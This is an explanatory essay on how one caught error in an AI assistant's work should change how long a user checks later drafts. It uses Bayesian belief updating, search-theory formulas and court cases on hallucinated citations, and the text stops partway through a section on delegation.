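# How one caught error changes the cost of checking an AI assistant

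## What cost does a caught error leave behind?

A user who finds a mistake in an AI assistant's work may read its later answers more closely, give it less work, or carry on as before. The first two responses keep taking up the user's time after the mistake is fixed. Closer reading can be worth the time if it turns up further mistakes that would have done damage. Whether finding the first mistake leaves the user better or worse off therefore depends on many later tasks, most of which the assistant may get right.

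*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) gives the example of a one-page brief with figures from three companies' filings, the financial reports that listed companies must publish. An analyst needs ninety minutes to write it by hand. With an AI model drafting it, the analyst finishes in thirty-four minutes if they check the draft against the filings and correct the mistakes, or in six if they read it, like it and send it on. Suppose an analyst who checks the draft finds one wrong figure, such as a net income from the wrong quarter, and has fifty more briefs of the same kind to produce. They can check all fifty, check a few, go back to writing by hand, or attribute the mistake to bad luck.

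### Errors, checking, trust and reliance

An error is any part of the output that the person who asked for the work would send back. Lijo uses the same standard, which covers wrong figures, invented citations and failing tests in a computer program. The net income from the wrong quarter became a caught error when the analyst discovered it. It would also have counted if the analyst had only noticed in passing that the number looked odd. If the analyst had missed it, the brief would have gone to the client with an escaped error in it.

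Checking is the effort of finding out whether an output is right. It can fail, since an analyst may compare nine figures with the filings and misread the one that matters. Error visibility is the chance that a user who does a given amount of checking will notice an error when it occurs. A revenue figure with three extra digits is easy to notice, while a plausible figure from the wrong quarter is very hard to notice until someone opens the filing.

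The error rate is the share of the assistant's outputs that are wrong. The analyst does not know it and acts on a believed error rate, which may be far too high or far too low.

Trust is the user's attitude towards the assistant, which researchers usually measure by asking for a rating. Reliance is acting on the assistant's output, whatever the user thinks of it. After a caught error, trust, checking and reliance don't always change together. With a deadline in an hour, the analyst may trust the assistant less and still send the next draft unread. They may trust it as much as before but check every line because this client complains. Or they may stop using it for figures, which reduces reliance and leaves none of its figures to check.

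Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, make much the same distinctions in a review of studies in which people used AI systems to get something done. They separate skepticism (recognizing that a response may be wrong or need checking), verification (checking it against another source, which they split into attempts and successes) and reliance. Skepticism in their sense concerns a particular response, so it is narrower than trust in the assistant as a whole. A person can doubt an answer and use it anyway, or reject it without finding anything wrong.

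All eighteen studies in the review's table examine reliance, but only six examine verification and two examine skepticism. When researchers measure more than one of these, the results can diverge. In one experiment the review covers, drawing people's attention to sources made them more skeptical of AI in general, but particular pieces of AI-generated misinformation influenced them about as much as before. A drop in trust ratings after a caught error is therefore weak evidence that people have started checking.

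### From control rooms to chatbots

Blanchard and colleagues took the distinction between attitude and behavior from older research on automation. Psychologists had studied operators of automated plants, and pilots who flew with autopilots and warning systems, because they must keep deciding when to watch the machine and when to attend to something else. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this work in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). Operators monitored automation poorly when other tasks competed for their attention, a failing called complacency. Both experts and novices showed it, and simple practice did not remove it. Imperfect decision aids also led people into omission errors, in which they miss a problem because the aid did not flag it, and commission errors, in which they follow the aid's wrong advice. Much of what psychologists know about how people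 behave after an aid has failed comes from laboratory experiments in this tradition, including some with a simulated spacecraft life-support system.

Chatbots made checking harder to organize. A warning light is on or off, and an operator can learn what a false alarm looks like. Blanchard and colleagues point out that a chatbot's wrong answer can be as fluent and confident as a right one. Its reader is also usually trying to finish a task rather than judge whether a statement is true. Agents, which are assistants that carry out many steps on their own, add to the difficulty because the user may see only the finished brief and none of the lookups behind it. The checker can now also be an AI. In Lijo's experiment, one AI model reviewed another's drafts, so the results are not direct evidence about human analysts.

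### What a task is worth once errors count

To compare the analyst's options, time and mistakes have to go into one sum. In minutes per task:

net value = unaided time − (prompting + waiting + checking + repairing) − (chance of an escaped error × its later cost)

The shorter form uses components from Lijo. Lijo's own version counts against the assistant only the escaped errors beyond those the worker would have let through alone. The shorter form treats the handwritten brief as free of errors, which makes working by hand look better than it is.

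Suppose that one in ten drafts of the ninety-minute brief contains a wrong figure. Prompting takes four minutes and waiting takes two. A full check against the filings takes eighteen minutes and catches nine in ten wrong figures, and each repair takes ten minutes. A draft with a wrong figure that the analyst finds and fixes therefore takes 4 + 2 + 18 + 10 = 34 minutes, as in the opening case. An error that escapes the check takes 600 minutes to fix later, the ten hours in Lijo's example. Averaged over many briefs, repairs take about one minute per draft. Errors escape in 1% of drafts, which adds an average of six minutes. The net value of a checked draft is therefore 90 − 4 − 2 − 18 − 1 − 6 = 59 minutes.

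An unchecked draft has a net value of 90 − 4 − 2 − 60 = 24 minutes. An analyst who skips the check saves 84 minutes a brief at first, but 60 of those minutes are spent later, often by somebody else, so a timesheet is a poor guide to whether checking was worth it. Even a small escape rate can undo a large saving. In another of Lijo's examples, a tool saves 18 minutes a task but lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks. At 600 minutes each, those errors cancel the whole gain.

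Whether checking every draft saves time depends on the error rate. If only one draft in fifty is wrong, a checked draft is worth about 65 minutes and an unchecked one 72, so checking everything loses time. With these numbers, the break-even error rate is about 3.4%, and below that rate checking takes more time than it saves. This calculation assumes a full check or none, but real checks vary in length. Lijo derives the best length from the mathematics of searching for a hidden object.

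### Two analysts, one discovery

Suppose two analysts, A and B, have the same skill, the same assistant and the same fifty briefs to complete. Their first drafts contain the same wrong figure, which only A notices. The residual verification cost is the extra checking A does on later drafts, compared with B, because A caught the error. It excludes the ten minutes A spends repairing the first brief and the damage from the error B missed.

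The assistant will make as many mistakes in A's fifty drafts as in B's, because only A's opinion of it has changed. So the extra checking can be worthwhile for A only if A's new belief is more accurate than the old one, or happens to push A towards the better policy anyway.

To measure this difference, an experimenter has to choose at random which users encounter a visible error, then observe both groups on the same later tasks. Comparing users who have caught errors with users who have not cannot measure it, because people who check a lot catch more errors and would have checked a lot anyway.

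Suppose that A reacts by checking all fifty drafts in full, while B checks none. With the figures used above, the difference over the fifty drafts comes out as follows, in minutes:

| | One draft in ten wrong | One draft in fifty wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Extra time on drafts that were right | 810 | 882 |
| Extra time on drafts that were wrong | 90 | 18 |
| Repairs | 45 | 9 |
| Later cost avoided | 2,700 | 540 |
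| A's gain or loss against B | +1,755 | −369 |

The first part of the residual cost is the time A spends checking drafts that were right, which makes up nearly all of the extra checking in both columns. A can't skip these drafts, because A has to check a draft to know whether it is right. A also catches later errors, an average of 4.5 in the first column and 0.9 in the second, and this benefit should be counted alongside the cost. Getting it takes the time A spends checking and repairing the drafts that were wrong.

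The table leaves out the remaining part, lost use, because A kept using the assistant for everything. If A writes some of the briefs by hand instead, A loses the net value that B gets from an unchecked draft, which is 24 minutes per brief when one draft in ten is wrong and 72 when one in fifty is. A log of A's checking time would not show this loss, and might even show an improvement, because A has no drafts to check for those briefs. In a study that records only checking, a user who has stopped using the assistant can therefore look like one who has recovered.

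### How often assistants were wrong in 2026

Which column of the table is more realistic depends heavily on the task. During the experiment, Lijo had Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model from the AI company Anthropic, draft 140 briefs of the kind described here. Each gave revenue, net income and operating margin for three companies, from filings that postdate the model's training data. The model made no errors. If the drafts are treated as independent trials, the error rate is below 2.1% at 95% confidence. That assumption is generous, since the drafts drew on only twenty sets of filings, but a rate that low would put the analyst's fifty briefs in the right-hand column or beyond it.

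The same model did far worse on harder questions about the same sort of document. Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* (2026) tests AI agents on work a junior financial analyst might do, and its questions often require combining several filings. Graders give partial credit, but a response that gets an essential fact wrong scores zero. By late October 2026, Claude Haiku 5.5 had scored 54.1%, and the best model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, had scored 65.4%. The best score was 81.8% on questions that ask for reported figures and simple calculations from them, and 34.5% on financial modeling. These scores aren't strictly error rates, but the gap between them and 140 clean briefs is too wide for grading alone to explain. If an analyst's fifty briefs gradually shift from copying figures to adjusting them, the assistant's error rate could rise without the analyst noticing.

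News questions fall in between. In February 2026, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues asked six commercial chatbots with web search 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC reports (*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, 2026). The best of them, Gemini 3 Flash, answered 95.6% correctly, or about one wrong answer in 23. GPT-5 answered 85.0% correctly, or about one wrong in seven. Both models have since had successors. The best systems' accuracy fell by 11–13% when they had to answer without a list of options, which is how people normally ask. When the researchers added a subtly false premise to the question, models that had scored 88–96% fell to between 19% and 70%. Users who misremember a detail when they ask a question can therefore get more wrong answers.

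Any such figure also depends on what the tester counts as an error. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) examined 565 clinical notes drafted from the same 142 consultations by three commercial AI scribes, programs that write up consultations for doctors. They had two AI models try to refute each suspected error and kept those that survived. By this standard, 31.3% of the notes contained at least one error, such as a physical examination recorded in the note of a telephone call. When they varied the review standard on a sample of the notes, the share with an error ranged from 28% to 97%. A doctor who hears that a third of notes contain errors therefore needs to know which errors were counted to make much use of the figure. A doctor who would send back only notes with dangerous errors faces a lower rate than one who would send back a note for any omission.

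An assistant's error rate can also change when its developer changes the model. In OpenAI's 2025 chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, 22.0% of responses from o3 had at least one major incorrect claim, compared with 4.8% from its successor, gpt-5-thinking. Someone who had accurately estimated this rate for o3 and kept the same estimate after the switch would have thought such responses were more than four times as common as they were.

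## How much should one error change what a user believes?

An analyst who finds a wrong figure should revise their estimate of the assistant's error rate. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a belief given new evidence, gives the size of the revision. It can be very small or very large, depending on what the analyst had reason to believe before.

Bayes' rule compares explanations by how probable each one made the evidence. Suppose the analyst thinks the assistant gets either 1% or 5% of its briefs wrong, and considers the lower rate ten times as likely. An error is five times as probable at 5% as at 1%, so finding one reduces the odds in favor of the lower rate from 10:1 to 2:1. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), a study of how users revise their beliefs about an AI, uses this rule as its benchmark for rational belief.

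A correct brief is also evidence, but only weak evidence, because an assistant with either error rate nearly always produces one (99% of the time against 95%). It takes about 39 correct briefs to cancel one error. A user who gives an error far more weight than a correct brief may therefore be reasoning well.

### An error rate that is uncertain but steady

Suppose that the assistant has the same chance of getting each brief wrong, and that the analyst is unsure what the chance is. The Beta distribution, a curve over all the possible rates, is a common way to write down such a belief. Its two parameters work like counts of outputs the analyst has already seen. *On the Trust and Trust Modelling for the Future Fully-Connected Digital World* (2021), a survey of mathematical models of trust, interprets them as the successes and failures that someone expects in advance. Here the errors come first,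 so an analyst with a Beta(1, 99) belief reasons as if they had seen one wrong brief and 99 right ones. New briefs add to the counts:

believed error rate = (prior errors + new errors) ÷ (prior briefs + new briefs)

The believed error rate starts at 1 in 100, or 1%. If the next brief is wrong, it rises to 2 in 101, or about 2%. A colleague with a Beta(10, 990) belief also starts at 1%, but the same error raises the colleague's estimate only to 11 in 1,001, or about 1.1%. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates for any real assistant.

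The size of the change depends on the strength of the prior, which is how much experience the starting belief is worth. The new error is one brief among about a hundred for the analyst and one among about a thousand for the colleague. *Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026) includes the same idea in a theoretical model of what people learn from checking an AI's verdicts. In the model, the accuracy a user expects from a stated error rate counts as much as a certain number of verdicts the user has seen firsthand. The smaller that number, the more one error changes the user's belief. A user who has only a developer's claim to rely on might reasonably set the number low.

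To judge whether people overreact to errors, researchers have to decide how many observations a person's starting belief is worth. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) compares people's beliefs about an AI with a Bayesian benchmark over 720 blocks of trials, each covering one participant on one task. For 216 of the blocks, the benchmark uses a fallback value that makes the starting belief worth ten observations. With that value, someone who expects a 1% error rate should move to 10% after a single error. If the belief were worth a hundred observations, they should move only to 2%. A participant who went from 1% to 6% would be underreacting by the first standard and overreacting by the second.

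Lijo's 140 clean briefs show how experience builds up a prior. Someone who started out treating every error rate as equally likely would estimate the rate at 0.7% after 140 clean briefs, and one error would then raise the estimate to 1.4%. If all the briefs from each of the twenty sets of filings count as only one brief, the estimate is 4.5% before the error and 8.7% after it.

The change in belief also wears off slowly. Both the analyst and the colleague need 99 correct briefs in a row to get back to 1%, because one error in 100 briefs is a 1% error rate. The difference between a user who caught the error and one who missed it lasts even longer. Suppose analysts A and B both start from Beta(1, 99), and only A notices that the next brief is wrong, while B counts it as correct. A's believed error rate is then twice B's. Both rates fall as correct briefs come in, but A's stays twice B's no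 matter how many there are.

### Two possible kinds of assistant

A new user may instead suspect that the assistant is either good at this work or very bad at it. Suppose the analyst thinks there is a 90% chance that the assistant gets 1% of briefs wrong and a 10% chance that it gets 20% wrong. The expected error rate is then 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20%, or 2.9%.

Of 1,000 analysts in this position, 900 would have the good assistant, and nine of them would get an error in their next brief. The other 100 would have the bad assistant, and 20 of them would get an error. Of the 29 analysts who see an error, 20, or 69%, therefore have the bad assistant. After one error, the believed error rate is 0.31 × 1% + 0.69 × 20%, or about 14%.

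Correct briefs then lower the believed error rate quickly, because the bad assistant is unlikely to produce many in a row. Each one multiplies the odds of having the bad assistant by 0.80 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.81. After fourteen correct briefs, the believed rate is back to about 2.9%, and after twenty it is lower than before the error. A second error straight after the first would have raised it to nearly 20%.

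| Starting belief | Before the error | After one error | 10 correct briefs later | 20 correct briefs later | 100 correct briefs later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady rate, Beta(1, 99) | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.8% | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| Steady rate, Beta(10, 990) | 1.0% | 1.1% | 1.1% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| Two kinds of assistant | 2.9% | 14.1% | 5.0% | 1.6% | 1.0% |

If the assistant's error rate is steady, one caught error should make a user slightly more suspicious for a long time. If the assistant may be one of two kinds, the increase in suspicion should be large but brief. Only the larger increase would make a full check worth the time for the ninety-minute brief, which has a break-even error rate of about 3.4%.

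*Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) derives similar reasoning from general axioms. In its model, a person receives a signal and a description of the process behind it, but thinks a different process may have produced it. The person uses the signal to revise their trust in the description too. If a developer describes its assistant as 99% accurate, and the analyst sees a 90% chance that the description is right and a 10% chance that the assistant is the bad one, one error lowers the analyst's trust in the description from 90% to 31%.

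An error changes the analyst's belief much less when it follows a long run of correct work. After thirty correct briefs, the analyst is almost certain of having the good assistant, and an error raises the believed error rate to only about 1.1%. This holds as long as the assistant stays the same. When a developer replaces the model, the old record is weaker evidence, and an early error from the new model should again change the analyst's belief a lot.

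### When errors share a cause

One formula gives the jump in every row of the table:

believed rate after an error = r + c × (1 − r)

Here r is the error rate the user believed before the error, and c is the correlation, in the user's beliefs, between an error on one brief and an error on the next. c is 0 if an error on one brief doesn't change the chance of an error on the next, and 1 if it makes an error on the next certain. The correlation is about 0.001 for Beta(10, 990), 0.01 for Beta(1, 99) and 0.115 for the two kinds of assistant. A strong reaction to one error makes sense if the assistant's errors tend to share a cause, and much less sense if each is a separate accident.

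The net income from the wrong quarter may be a slip that will not recur. Or the assistant may treat every company's financial year as ending in December, in which case it may pick the wrong quarter for any company whose year ends in June. The analyst should then be very suspicious of the briefs on those companies and hardly more suspicious of the rest. A single estimate of the assistant's error rate would be too low for the companies whose year ends in June and too high for the others.

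Errors in lawyers' filings can share a cause. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a trademark case in which a lawyer filed a brief with 13 fake citations and fictitious quotations attributed to eight real cases. After opposing counsel exposed them, the lawyer presented more false citations in a reply to the court and in a new brief. The lawyer was still using the same research methods and not checking citations. Anyone who found the first fake therefore had good reason to suspect the others.

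A reader can also spot a real pattern and get its cause wrong. In an American asylum case, an immigration judge noticed that the applicant's statement and a supporting affidavit both had "die heart" for "diehard", and speculated that the applicant had forged the affidavit. Judge Posner (2007), in *Kadia, Henry A. v. Mukasey, Michael*, pointed out that the spelling is a common variant in Cameroon, where the applicant came from. The regional spelling explained the match, so the match was not evidence of forgery.

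The same issue arises when a user moves from one kind of task to another. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* found that users carried their beliefs about an AI over to new tasks, and treated this as irrational because a rational agent would start afresh. That standard is right if the AI's accuracy on one task doesn't help predict its accuracy on the next. If the same fault could affect both, Bayes' rule requires the user to carry over some of the suspicion.

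### Users catch the errors they can notice

The calculations so far assume that the analyst finds out whether every brief was right. Trattner assumes the same, for a setting where people read a correct explanation after each verdict. In an office, nobody supplies that explanation, so the analyst learns only about the errors they happen to notice while reading.

Caught errors are a skewed sample because users are more likely to notice absurd mistakes than plausible ones. An analyst who spots a revenue figure with three extra digits learns something about how often the assistant makes absurd mistakes, but little directly about how often it copies a plausible figure from the wrong quarter, which the analyst would probably miss. The absurd figure is evidence about plausible errors only if the same weakness causes both.

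One document can contain both sorts of error. Bloomberg Government's *Judge Slams Patent Lawyers for AI-Hallucinated Cites in Brief* (2025) reports that a judge found nonexistent citations in a brief, along with misrepresentations of authorities it cited. A quick search can reveal that a case does not exist, but someone has to read a real case to find out that a brief misrepresents it.

A careful check can also miss errors. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, published one law firm's account of how a faulty citation got into an expert's declaration for Anthropic. The firm's reviewers had opened the article, confirmed that it supported the expert's point, and corrected the volume and page numbers, but they did not notice that the citation gave the wrong title and authors.

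Errors that nobody notices can raise trust. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (2019) examines a model by Eric Olsson in which people judge a source by how well its statements fit what they already believe. Suppose a user thinks a source is right nine times in ten, and holds that belief as firmly as if it came from ten observations. Under Olsson's equations, a statement that the user already considers 90% likely raises the source's expected reliability from 90% to about 91%, while one that the user considers 10% likely lowers it to about 86%. The changes are the same whether the statements are true or false, so a wrong but plausible figure slightly raises the user's trust in the assistant.

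Ars Technica's *Judge admits nearly being persuaded by AI hallucinations in court filing* (2025) gives an example of such an error almost going unnoticed. Michael Wilner, a retired judge overseeing part of a case, at first believed that invented citations were real and almost put them into an order. If he had not discovered that they were invented, they would have given him no reason to trust the lawyers less.

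Selection also changes how quickly suspicion should fade. In the example with two kinds of assistant, fourteen correct briefs undo the effect of one error if the analyst knows that they are correct. If the analyst only skims the briefs and catches only three in ten of the errors, whichever assistant made them, undoing that effect takes about 51 briefs with no visible error. The bad assistant would get through fourteen skimmed briefs without a visible error about four times in ten.

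### False in one thing, false in everything

Courts have long had to decide how to treat the rest of a witness's testimony when part of it proves false. The most extreme answer is the maxim *falsus in uno, falsus in omnibus*, "false in one thing, false in ...". Applied to an assistant, it would set the correlation in the formula at 1, so a single error would make everything else the assistant said worthless.

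Historians have traced the maxim in English courts to the treason trials of the late seventeenth century, and it is probably older. It was mandatory at first, but by the early nineteenth century English judges were telling juries that they could choose whether to disbelieve a witness who had sworn falsely about one fact. Lord Ellenborough remarked in 1809 that such a person might still feel bound by a later oath.

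Associate Judge Harris wrote in a 1980 District of Columbia opinion that the mandatory version survived in the United States only in Georgia, and that many courts had rejected even the permissive one. Some courts still use the permissive version. The Ninth Circuit's *1.14 Credibility of Witnesses*, a model jury instruction last updated in August 2026, lets jurors disbelieve everything from a witness who deliberately said something untrue about an important matter, or accept the parts they think are true. Indian courts do not apply the maxim at all. The Supreme Court of India (2023) rejected the argument that eyewitnesses could not be believed about one death because a lower court had disbelieved them about another.

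Where courts allow the maxim, they usually reserve it for lies. The Alabama opinion *Childs v. State* quotes an earlier ruling that the falsity "must result from design, and not from mere mistake". Posner called the maxim discredited and criticized the immigration judge for treating innocent mistakes like lies. One of the supposed inconsistencies was an arrest that the applicant dated to 8 January 2000 in testimony and to 28 January in writing, more than four years after the event. In another asylum case, *Li v. Eric Holder, Jr*, Judge Bea (2013) upheld the maxim, but only for willful falsehoods about material facts. The applicant had contradicted herself about her passport and her church attendance. The court let these contradictions count against her separate claim of a forced abortion, because both claims depended on her honesty. Bea added that the maxim should not apply to facts that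 other evidence can prove, such as having two children.

Bayes' rule supports distinguishing lies from mistakes. An honest witness rarely lies about something important, so a lie is strong evidence of dishonesty, which can affect anything the witness has a motive to lie about. Honest and dishonest witnesses both mix up dates, so a wrong date does little to tell them apart.

The likely cause of an error is a better guide to how reliable an assistant's other answers are than whether anyone is to blame for it. A wrong figure does not usually show intent, but its cause can still affect other answers. An assistant that invents one citation without meaning to deceive may invent others in the same way.

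Some judges have been severe about innocent errors too. In January 2025, in *Kohls v. Ellison*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota excluded the whole declaration of Jeff Hancock, a Stanford communication professor. The declaration cited two articles that GPT-4o had invented and gave the wrong authors for a third. The judge accepted that the errors were unintentional but wrote that the fake citations "shatter" Hancock's credibility. Her reasoning was partly about reliability, since Hancock had not used the reference software he normally uses to validate citations, and partly about the seriousness of a statement made under penalty of perjury. NWSidebar's *Federal Court Excludes Expert for AI ‘Hallucinated’ Citations* (2026) describes a similar ruling in Tacoma in August 2026, where the court dismissed the claims because the plaintiff did not have enough evidence without the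 excluded report.

The law firm's statement for Anthropic (2025) called the faulty citation in the declaration for Anthropic an honest mistake. The judge struck out only the paragraph that relied on the citation, but said that the error undermined the credibility of the whole declaration, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Partly Strikes Anthropic Expert's Report, Citing AI Error* (2025).

When a court throws out an expert's testimony, it also gives the next expert a reason to check their citations. But an analyst who throws out forty-nine other briefs because of one error does not make the assistant more careful, so the only good reason to do it is that the error suggests the other briefs are unreliable too.

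## How much extra checking is worth paying for?

A user who comes to think that an assistant is wrong more often than they had thought has reason to check its work for longer. How much longer depends on how quickly checking finds errors and how much damage a missed error does. The earlier calculation for the ninety-minute brief allowed only a full eighteen-minute check or no check. An analyst can also check a draft for three minutes and then send it, so they have to decide when to stop.

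### Checking as a search

Lijo treats checking as a search for something that may not be there, using a theory that Bernard Koopman set out in a 1946 report for the US Navy. Suppose that a draft contains an error and that the analyst looks for it steadily, with no idea where it is. Then

chance of finding the error in V minutes = 1 − e^(−V/κ)

Here κ (kappa) is the average time needed to find an error that is there, and e is about 2.718. If κ is five minutes, a checker finds 63% of errors in the first five minutes and 63% of the rest in the next five. *On the true detection probability of the uniformly optimal search plan* lists this curve among the most frequently used in search theory.

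The best length for a check also depends on q, the chance that the draft is wrong, on R, the minutes it takes to repair an error the analyst finds, and on C, the minutes an escaped error costs later. Checking, repairs and later costs together come to an average of

expected minutes = V + qC − q(C − R)(1 − e^(−V/κ))

The first minute of checking finds an error with a probability of about q/κ, and each error found saves C − R minutes. Checking is therefore worth starting only if q(C − R)/κ is more than 1, which means that q has to be above the break-even error rate:

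q* = κ/(C − R)

Each further minute finds less than the one before, because the analyst has probably already found any error the draft contained. After V minutes, the return on another minute has shrunk by a factor of e^(−V/κ). The analyst should stop when another minute of checking would save only a minute, so the best length is

V = κ ln(q/q*)

where ln is the natural logarithm. If q is below q*, the best check is no check.

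In Lijo's example κ is 5, R is 10 and C is 600, so q* is 5/590, or about 0.85%. An analyst who believes that 1% of drafts are wrong should check each one for 0.8 minutes. At 2% they should check for 4.3 minutes, and at 10% for 12.3 minutes.

This break-even rate is much lower than the 3.4% found earlier for the eighteen-minute check. That check catches nine errors in ten, which corresponds to a κ of about 7.8. If the same analyst could stop whenever they liked, the rate would fall to 1.3%, because a check finds errors fastest in its first few minutes. An analyst with a κ of 5 also searches faster, which lowers the rate further.

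When the assistant's error rate is above the break-even rate, an analyst who knows the true error rate and checks for the best length of time lets through errors in 0.85% of drafts. That figure is the same whether the assistant gets 2% or 20% of drafts wrong, because the analyst spends longer checking a worse assistant's work. A better assistant saves the analyst time, but it doesn't make the finished work more accurate until it is good enough to leave unchecked.

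### What one caught error adds

If analysts A and B both start with a Beta(1, 99) belief and only A notices an error, A's believed error rate stays twice B's. As long as both are checking, A should check for longer by

κ ln(q/q*) − κ ln(½q/q*) = κ ln 2

where q is A's believed rate. With a κ of 5, that is about 3.5 minutes per brief. The later cost of an escaped error drops out of the difference, so it affects how long the extra checking lasts but not how much of it there is at first.

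Suppose that every later brief is correct and that both analysts find this out. After 17 correct briefs, B's believed rate has fallen to the break-even rate, and B stops checking. A's extra checking then shrinks, and it ends after 135 correct briefs. By then A has spent about 242 minutes more than B on checking, without finding any errors.

The next table gives the extra minutes for the three starting beliefs used earlier. The last row is for the analyst who thinks the assistant may be bad.

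| Starting belief | Next brief | After 10 correct briefs | After 50 correct briefs | Total over 50 briefs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady rate, Beta(1, 99) | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 153 | 242 |
| Steady rate, Beta(10, 990) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 24 | 113 |
| Two kinds of assistant | 8.5 | 7.1 | 0.0 | 146 | 146 |

The largest of these increases in checking time averages about three minutes a brief over the analyst's fifty briefs, for work that takes ninety minutes by hand. The timing of the extra checking varies more than the total. An analyst who suspects a bad assistant does nearly all of it in the first 25 briefs, while one with a strong prior adds half a minute to each of the next 180.

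These totals depend heavily on how much time an escaped error wastes. If it wastes one hour instead of ten, the break-even rate is 10%, so neither A nor B should check, and the caught error adds no checking time. If it wastes a hundred hours, A should check for 3.5 minutes longer than B on nearly 1,100 correct briefs before the difference starts to shrink.

Whether A's extra checking is worth the time depends on the true error rate. Suppose A checks as if 2% of briefs were wrong and B as if 1% were. If the true rate is 2%, A's extra 3.5 minutes of checking save an average of 5 minutes later, a net gain of 1.5 minutes per brief. If the true rate is 1%, they save only 2.5 minutes, and A loses 1 minute per brief. So even when the error was only bad luck, the extra checking saves most of the time it takes, because it still catches some errors. If the assistant is wrong only once in a thousand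 briefs, A loses 3.2 minutes per brief.

### The cost of a mistaken belief

Lijo derives a general formula for losses of this kind. Suppose that a user believes the error rate is m times lower than it is, but still checks a little. They save κ ln m minutes of checking per task and let through m times as many errors. The extra errors cost κ(m − 1) minutes after allowing for repairs, so the loss per task is

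loss = κ(m − 1 − ln m)

The formula also covers a user who overestimates the rate, in which case m is less than 1. With a κ of 5, a user loses 33.5 minutes per task if the believed rate is ten times too low, and 7 minutes if it is ten times too high. Checking time depends on the logarithm of the believed rate, so even a large overestimate adds only a moderate amount of checking, while the damage from an underestimate grows in proportion to m. Lijo concludes that if people must misjudge the rate, they should overestimate it.

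That advice holds only if the assistant's true error rate is above the break-even rate of 0.85%. Below that, any checking wastes time, so a user who underestimates the error rate loses nothing. Claude Haiku 5.5 drafted 140 briefs without an error, but that result is consistent with any error rate up to about 2.1%, so its true rate could be above or below break-even.

A user needs many more correct drafts to be confident that the error rate is below 0.85%. An assistant that is wrong exactly 0.85% of the time has a 5% chance of producing 352 correct drafts in a row. Lijo therefore requires 352 audited drafts without an error before a user stops checking, which gives 95% confidence that the assistant is good enough. Dividing 3 by the break-even rate gives roughly the same number.

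If one audited draft turns out to be wrong, the user needs to audit 558 drafts in total to meet this standard with the same confidence. At eighteen minutes each, the additional 206 audits take about 62 hours, compared with the four hours that A spends in the example above.

The two figures differ so much because they are based on different standards for when to stop checking. A user who only wants to save time on average can stop once they estimate that the error rate is below the break-even rate. Someone who started out treating every error rate as equally likely would reach that point after 116 correct drafts. Requiring 95% confidence that the rate is below break-even makes more sense for a company about to stop checking permanently, because it may not discover later that it was wrong.

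### When nobody reveals which drafts were right

A's extra checking decreases on schedule only because A learns that each later brief was correct. A four-minute check cannot show that, because it would miss more than 40% of errors.

*PA-User* (Zerhoudi, 2026) simulates users who learn less from work they have not checked. Each user holds a Beta belief about how reliable a type of source is. An item the user has verified counts as one observation, while an item they accept unchecked counts as only 0.3, because they would notice only obvious failures. If every later brief counted as 0.3 of a correct one for both A and B, A's extra checking would last for 450 briefs and take about 800 minutes. The real total would probably be lower, because A checks most of these briefs at least in part. The 0.3 is also assumed rather than measured from how people learn.

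Zerhoudi's users also have a limited supply of effort, which checking uses up and which recovers between sessions. They verified 34.5% of items with this limit and 70.2% without it. Lijo sets no such limit and treats the tenth hour of checking in a week as no harder than the first. A tired analyst who spends four extra minutes checking one brief may spend four fewer on the next.

A user who gives the assistant less work after an error also learns more slowly. Researchers call this the hot stove effect. People avoid whatever has gone badly, so they get little evidence that could correct a bad impression. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (2024) shows that a bad impression lasts too long even if it only leads people to try something less often, rather than avoid it completely. If A gave the assistant only one brief in five, A would have to get through 675 briefs to see 135 correct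 ones from the assistant.

B has the opposite problem. After 17 correct briefs, B stops checking and then learns only about errors that are obvious or lead to a complaint. If the assistant gets worse, B may not notice for a long time. Trattner also assumes that people examine an aid's output when they doubt it, but in that model, explanations reveal errors to trusting users too. Without such feedback, a user who trusts the assistant may never find a reason to doubt it.

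An occasional full check would help both analysts. It would take B some time now, but B would learn whether leaving the other drafts unchecked was still a good idea. The formula for the best length omits this benefit because it counts only a check's effect on the current draft.

### Other ways of finding errors

The search curve assumes that an error is equally easy to find in every minute of the check. Some checks start slowly, for example because the analyst has to open three filings before comparing any figures. Lijo tried a curve for such checks, and another in which the easy errors turn up early and the rest take much longer. The logarithmic rule for checking time failed with both curves. Users who overestimated the assistant still never worked more slowly or let fewer errors through in the twelve comparisons, and in eleven they worked faster and let more errors through.

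On the slow-starting curve, a caught error has a more abrupt effect. With the same costs as before, the break-even rate is about 1.3%, and a check of one or two minutes is never worthwhile. B, at 1%, should not check, while A, at 2%, should check for 6.8 minutes. A should shorten the checks slightly after each correct brief, then stop checking altogether after about fifty.

Lijo also assumes that the analyst keeps checking for the planned time after finding an error. An analyst who stops at the first error lets slightly fewer errors through as the assistant gets worse, from 0.84% of drafts when 2% are wrong to 0.60% when 30% are. The difference is negligible at the low error rates in the example.

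For a caught error, the more important assumption is that the analyst has no idea where to look. That no longer holds once they have found a quarter mixed up for a company whose year ends in June. *On the true detection probability of the uniformly optimal search plan* (2023) sets out the best way to search several locations, which is to search each one until the return on further effort falls to the same level everywhere. Suppose that the analyst considers the June company's figures ten times as likely to be wrong as another company's, and that an error in one company's figures takes an average of 1.7 minutes to find. They should then spend about 3.8 minutes longer on the June company, and no longer than before on a brief without such a company.

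### How one error could end delegation

Lijo's analyst always uses the assistant and only decides how long to check. In *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026), the worker can also do the task by hand. The worker chooses how often to delegate and how hard to check, weighing the effort against the rewards of success and the penalties for failure.

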